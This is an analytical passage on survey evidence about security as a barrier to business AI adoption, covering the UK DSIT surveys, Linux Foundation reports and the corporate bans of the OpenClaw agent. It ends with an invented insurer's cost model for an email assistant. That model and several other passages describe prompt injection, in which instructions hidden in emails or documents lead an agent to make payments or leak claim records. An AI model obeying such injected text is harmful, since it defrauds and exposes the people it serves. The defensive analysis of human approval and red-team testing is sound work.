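### Surveys in which security deters few firms

The UK government's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (DSIT, 2024) reports the reasons 193 businesses gave in early 2024 for neither using AI nor planning to use it. The most common, at 44%, was that they had not identified a need for AI, while 10% hadn't thought about it or didn't know enough, 9% weren't interested and 8% considered their business too small. Only 6%, or about 12 businesses, named the security of AI models and systems. That category included data security and confidentiality, so even fewer may have been worried about an attack.

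Few businesses named security partly because a business that sees no use for AI has no reason to think about its risks. But even without the 44% that saw no use for it, at most about 11% of the remaining businesses named security. The sample is a bigger limitation, because the 193 businesses that answered were a minority of the 1,059 that told interviewers they had no plans for AI. The researchers did not weight the results, so the percentages describe only the businesses that answered.

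For DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, interviewers telephoned 3,500 businesses with at least five employees between February and May 2025, and the researchers weighted the answers by business size and sector. They found that 16% of businesses used AI and another 5% planned to. The most common barriers were the lack of an identified use (71%) and limited skills or knowledge (60%). Unclear regulation came up in 28% of answers, cost in 23% and ethical concerns in 22%.

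The published list of barriers does not include security. Respondents could give another reason, and 5% did, but people who have just heard a list of answers tend to choose from it. The ranking therefore doesn't show whether security deterred many businesses or few.

In answer to a second question, about what had hindered wider use of AI, 2% of the 700 businesses already using it mentioned confidentiality or data protection. This item is missing from the otherwise similar list of barriers, so the researchers probably created it afterwards from answers that people volunteered. If so, the 2% is not comparable with the 26% who cited unclear regulation, which was one of the prepared answers.

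The better evidence comes from 100 follow-up interviews of up to an hour each. Most interviewees said that their concerns about trust had not prevented or delayed deployment, although the report doesn't say how many. It lists only a few exceptions:

- Some businesses were put off by media reports of hacking or unreliability.
- One was less keen to deploy AI because a client had security concerns.
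- One postponed buying a new product until it became more reliable.
- One transport business tested cameras that should have detected people and moving objects around its trucks, and did not introduce them more widely because they were unreliable.

The last two concerned accidental errors, and only the first clearly involved attackers. Elsewhere in the report, however, some businesses say they had not deployed AI because they worried about the safety of client and customer data. Businesses with no plans for AI also feared that someone might mishandle their data, get into it without permission or sell it. "Most" therefore allows for a minority that security concerns did deter.

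### Surveys in which security deters more

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, reported much more concern. Its press release said that 48% of organisations named security concerns as the top barrier to AI adoption, up from 17% in 2024 (Linux Foundation, 2026). The full *2026 State of Tech Talent Report* (Gerosa, Lawson and Hermansen, 2026) shows that this figure measures something different.

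In February 2026, researchers asked 400 people who hire or train IT staff about the primary challenges of adopting "new technologies", which could be anything from AI to a new database. Respondents could select as many challenges as they liked and did not have to say which was the biggest. The option that combined security and privacy was selected by 48%, and budget constraints by 47%. A one-point difference in a sample of 400 could easily be chance.

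The evidence for a steep rise from 17% is also weaker than it looks, because it depends almost entirely on the 2024 sample, the smallest of the three. Only 77 people answered the question that year, so the 17% represents about 13 of them. The jump to 45% in 2025 is too large to be due to chance alone, but the 2024 question offered fewer answer options, and the two years may have attracted different kinds of respondents. The increase to 48% in 2026 is well within the margin of error.

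In a separate question about AI, Gerosa and colleagues asked respondents to choose up to three barriers to getting value from it, and 43% chose security concerns, ahead of managing costs (36%) and a general skills gap (34%). This doesn't show how many firms decided against adopting AI because of security concerns, since an organisation can struggle to get value from a system it has already deployed.

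The foundation's *2026 State of Tech Talent Europe Report* (2026) gives a similar figure of 51% for security as a barrier to new technologies. It also found a gap in AI security and risk management skills at 61% of organisations, compared with 57% in the worldwide report. The foundation sells training, and the worldwide report mainly recommends that organisations train their staff, so the foundation has an interest in finding a skills shortage.

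Other surveys suggest that security slows adoption. Help Net Security's *AI deployments are stretching enterprise security to its limits* describes a 2026 survey of security and technology executives by the network security company NetFoundry. More than half said that network changes, such as new firewall rules, added one to two weeks to an AI deployment, and the average delay was eight days. More than half also said that security reviews, compliance checks and coordination between teams were the biggest obstacles to making those changes.

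Eight days is a short delay for a system that may run for years. Many products without AI would also need new firewall rules, so AI does not account for all of the delay. NetFoundry's chief executive argues in the article that firewalls and similar tools were not designed for connections between machines, and the company benefits if customers see those tools as slow. The survey is better evidence that firms check AI systems before connecting them than that they reject them.

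### Why the results conflict

| Survey | Who answered | What they answered | Security item | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, early 2024 | 193 businesses with no plans to use AI | What has prevented you from using AI? | Security of AI, including confidentiality | 6% |
| UK, early 2025 | 3,500 businesses | Which factors prevent or prevented you from adopting AI? | None | No figure |
| International, 2026 | 400 people who hire or train IT staff | What are the primary challenges of adopting new technologies? | Security and privacy | 48% |
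| International, 2026 | The same 400 people | What are your top barriers to getting value from AI? | Security | 43% |

The samples differ so much that the results would probably conflict even if the questions were identical. After weighting, about half the businesses in the 2025 UK survey had five to nine employees, and 51% of all businesses did not see AI as relevant to them. In the Linux Foundation's sample, 52% of respondents worked for organisations that mainly sell IT products or services. The researchers also advertised the survey to the foundation's subscribers and members, who are likely to know more about software security than most small-business owners.

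The questions also measure different things, since an organisation can call security a challenge and still buy AI. In the Linux Foundation survey, 43% of organisations called security a top barrier to getting value from AI, but only 3% had no plans to use AI, so security could have kept at most 3% away from it entirely. In both the UK and international surveys, therefore, few organisations gave up AI altogether because of security.

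None of the surveys separates attacks from other security problems. "Security and privacy concerns" could also include employees leaking data and suppliers using customers' data. Data leaks were a leading worry in the surveys of executives and security staff, so they probably account for a good part of the 48%.

Concern probably also grows with use. A business starts to think about permissions, logs and suppliers when it tries to connect a system to something valuable. The 2025 UK survey gives some indirect support. Unclear regulation was a barrier for 28% of all businesses but 43% of those planning to adopt AI, presumably because the planners had looked into it. Among businesses using or planning to use each technology, 32% faced significant barriers with AI agents, compared with 18% for tools that produce text. Those barriers could be of any kind, and only 194 businesses answered about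 agents, so this comparison is weak evidence about attacks in particular.

If concern does grow with use, "security" may climb a list of barriers to AI because firms are using more of it and discovering its problems. A manager could misread that as a sign that rivals are pulling back. The surveys can't confirm this, because none of them followed the same firms over time. The explanation would fit the spread of agents, which are more exposed to attack than earlier systems, since the two UK surveys of early 2024 and early 2025.

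### Adopting without specific protection

Firms that fear attack might still adopt AI but take steps to protect it. However, of the 239 AI users in DSIT's 2024 survey, 47% had no cyber security practices specific to AI, 40% had some and 13% were unsure. Such practices were less common among businesses that bought ready-made products (31%) and more common among those that paid another company to develop their AI (63%), although only 35 businesses had done the latter.

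Even the 40% figure overstates how well businesses protect their AI from attack. The researchers asked the 150 businesses that had practices, or intended to have them, what these were. The largest group, 29%, did not know, and 27% mentioned firewalls for AI, which could mean a filter that inspects what people type into a model or just an ordinary network firewall. An ordinary firewall would not stop a malicious instruction in an email that the company wants to receive. Keeping personal data from third parties came next, at 19%, and 7% mentioned logins or passwords. These are sensible measures, but few are aimed at attacks that exploit how a model works.

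The 2025/2026 edition of the DSIT breaches survey was the first to include questions about AI. Researchers contacted a random sample of 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities between August and December 2025. Among the businesses, 21% had adopted some AI tools, 4% were adopting them and 6% were actively considering it. These three groups, 31% of all businesses, answered a question about managing the risks of AI.

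| Security practices to manage the risks of AI | Businesses | Charities |
|---|---|---|
| In place | 24% | 27% |
| Planned within 12 months | 38% | 37% |
| No plans | 31% | 28% |

The 24% figure understates protection among businesses that use AI, because it also covers businesses that are only considering AI and have nothing to protect yet. Businesses with the practices make up 24% of 31%, or about 7.4% of all businesses. Even if all of them had already adopted AI, they would make up only about 35% of the 21% of businesses that had. So at least six in ten businesses with AI tools either had no such practices or didn't know of any.

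This is lower than the 40% in the 2024 survey, but the two figures can't show a decline because the earlier survey deliberately included more medium and large businesses, which tend to have more security measures of every kind. The researchers did not weight the results to correct for this. The World Economic Forum's respondents, many of them security chiefs, reported a sharp rise in assessment before deployment.

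Some of the 38% who planned to introduce practices within a year will do so, but it is unclear how many, because it is easy to tell an interviewer that a sensible measure is planned. The next edition of the survey should show whether the share with practices has risen by a similar amount.

Businesses in the 2024 survey that had no specific practices, or no intention of introducing them, said that they had not considered the matter or did not know enough about it (14%), did not use AI for anything sensitive (14%), did not use it widely enough (11%), or were already covered by their general security (10%).

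The reason about sensitivity is often a good one. In DSIT's 2025 survey, 85% of the businesses that used AI used it to produce or process text, and only 7% used agents. A firm that drafts blog posts with a chatbot has little to lose from an attack on it, as long as nobody gives the chatbot confidential material. General security can also help, and 90% of the businesses in the 2024 survey had at least one general measure to govern or manage cyber risk. But general security helps most against break-ins, and many attacks on AI don't require one.

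Many firms also have people check AI outputs, though they may not think of this as a security measure. In the 2025 survey, 84% of AI users reported at least some human checking and 67% reported significant checking. A person who reads a draft before sending it could catch some injected instructions as well as ordinary mistakes. However, interviewees said that checking was usually up to whoever had used the tool, and only a few firms had a set procedure. An employee checking an AI summary of a supplier's document for factual errors may not notice that the supplier hid an instruction in the document.

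Firms also rely on their suppliers for security without asking much of them. In the breaches survey, 38% of businesses said security was not a major concern when they bought software because they bought from established companies, and another 12% did not consider it at all. Only 22% considered it to a large extent, compared with 69% of large businesses. In the 2024 survey, 39% of respondents did not expect AI companies to build any specific security features into their products, and a third were unsure.

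Together, the UK surveys suggest that protection depends more on a firm's size and how it buys software than on any judgement about attacks. Grosse and colleagues found that organisations also tended to have more defences if they had seen someone circumvent an AI system.

### A product that firms blocked

The clearest recent cases of organisations refusing to adopt an AI system involve OpenClaw, the open-source agent that MITRE analysed. It can run commands on a computer and connect to a person's other services, so an attacker who controls it can do the same. Because employees could install it themselves, firms first had to deal with unapproved use ("shadow AI") rather than a purchasing decision.

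Early in 2026 Jason Grad, who runs a technology start-up, sent his 20 employees a message about the tool OpenClaw. He called it "currently unvetted and high-risk for our environment" and told them to keep it off company hardware and away from accounts linked to work, according to Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*, which quotes a report by Wired. The word "currently" suggests that he was delaying adoption until someone had examined the tool. The same article describes an executive at Meta who told his team to keep OpenClaw off their work laptops or risk losing their jobs.

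In February, three large South Korean technology companies, Naver, Kakao and Danggeun, also banned OpenClaw, according to the OECD's *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks* (2026). The OECD entry mentions data exposure incidents and fears of leaks and cyberattacks. *OpenClaw proved high-agency AI works*, a blog post by the security company Adversa AI, quotes the firms' concern that the risks were "difficult for the company to manage or control".

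Accounts differ on what Meta did about OpenClaw and why. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026) lists Meta among the companies that banned the agent, and cites flaws that let attackers bypass its login or plant malicious content in its logs. Adversa AI says Meta acted after an internal incident. The quoted Wired report describes one executive's instruction to one team, not a company-wide ban. An AI system wrote the summaries in both OECD entries, so the Wired version is probably the safest to rely on.

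Chinese authorities encouraged some organisations to adopt the OpenClaw agent and barred others from using it. Adversa AI reports that local governments in Shenzhen, Wuxi and Hefei offered subsidies of up to 5 million yuan (roughly $720,000) to businesses that built OpenClaw applications. The industry ministry then barred the agent from banks, state-owned companies and government agencies. It can make sense to forbid a product in banks and subsidise it in small software companies, because the same weakness does far more damage in a bank. Adversa AI's post nonetheless calls the government "conflicted" and argues that firms need a security strategy instead of a ban. Adversa AI sells AI security, so this advice would bring it more customers.

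These cases show that security fears can stop a specific product quickly, but not that the firms turned away from AI, since Meta, Naver and Kakao all build AI themselves. OpenClaw was also easy to refuse because it was new, employees had adopted it on their own and no important process depended on it yet. A firm that had spent a year connecting an agent to its payment system would find it much harder to give that agent up.

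A ban also works only if the organisation can enforce it. In the NetFoundry survey, 90% of respondents were concerned about employees using AI tools without approval, and more than a third struggled to monitor what AI agents did. The DSIT researchers acknowledge that their 2025 survey can't detect unapproved use, because they spoke only to the person in charge of technology. Some of the businesses that reported not using AI were probably wrong.

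### The insurer's choice for System B

The invented insurer still has to decide about System B, the email assistant that can pay claims of up to £500. It estimates that full deployment would be worth £600,000 a year before losses from attacks. All the figures are invented.

Having an employee approve every payment would do little on its own, because most of the £50,000 cost of a successful injection comes from leaked claim records. If each attack obtained a single payment, approval would save at most £500 per attack. The insurer therefore requires an employee to approve both payments and any message that would send claim records outside the company. It expects this to cut the average loss per successful injection to £5,000. Staff time and slower replies reduce the value of the system to £550,000 a year.

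Using the earlier estimate of 200 attempts a year, the net value of each option depends on the chance that an attempt succeeds.

| Chance of success | Successful injections per year | Full deployment | Deployment with approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 | £590,000 | £549,000 |
| 1% | 2 | £500,000 | £540,000 |
| 10% | 20 | −£400,000 | £450,000 |

For example, the insurer does better with approval at both 1% and 10%. At 1% it expects two successful injections, which would cost £100,000 under full deployment, leaving £500,000, but only £10,000 with approval, leaving £540,000. At 10% it would lose money on full deployment but still gain £450,000 with approval.

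Approval costs £50,000 a year in lost value and saves £45,000 per successful injection, so it is worthwhile only if the insurer expects more than about 1.1 successful injections a year. With 200 attempts a year, that is a success rate of 0.56%. The red team measured 1%, but it could have got that result by chance if the true rate were as low as 0.3%, so full deployment might be the better choice.

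The two possible mistakes differ greatly in size, however. If the true rate is 0.1%, insisting on approval loses the insurer £41,000 a year, but if it is 10%, full deployment leaves the insurer £850,000 a year worse off than approval. An insurer that can't tell which rate is right should be willing to risk the smaller loss by insisting on approval.

Approval also makes the insurer's uncertainty matter less. If the insurer had to choose between full deployment and refusal, full deployment would be better only if fewer than 6% of attempts succeeded. The plausible range is 0.1% to 10%, so the insurer would need a much more precise estimate before it could decide. With approval, System B stays profitable unless more than 55% of attempts succeed, which is well above that range.

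For the same reason, the insurer would gain little by delaying. Waiting three months for more tests would cost about £135,000 in lost value at a 1% success rate. No plausible test result would make the insurer prefer rejecting the system to deploying it with approval, so it can launch with approval and continue testing while the system earns money.

The £5,000 is probably the least reliable number in this calculation. If approval works by stopping attacks completely, a fall from £50,000 to £5,000 means that the employee catches nine out of ten. The employee will see thousands of honest requests for every malicious one, and the security staff whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed feared that tired analysts would accept the system's output without checking it. At a 1% success rate, approval is worth having only if the employee catches more than half of the injections that would otherwise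 succeed, whereas at 10%, catching one in twenty would be enough.

The insurer could measure this by slipping fake malicious requests into the queue each month and counting how many the employee approves. The approval screen should also show the claimant's original email and the bank details on file, because the attacker may control System B's summary.

The calculation leaves out one benefit of approval, which is that System A would learn from fewer false claims that System B had paid.

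The insurer may later want to remove approval for some requests, such as small payments to a bank account that a claimant has used for years. To justify removing it entirely, the insurer would need good evidence that attacks succeed less than 0.56% of the time. By the rule of thumb for tests in which no attack succeeds, testers at least as capable and persistent as the expected attackers would have to send about 540 hostile emails without a single success.
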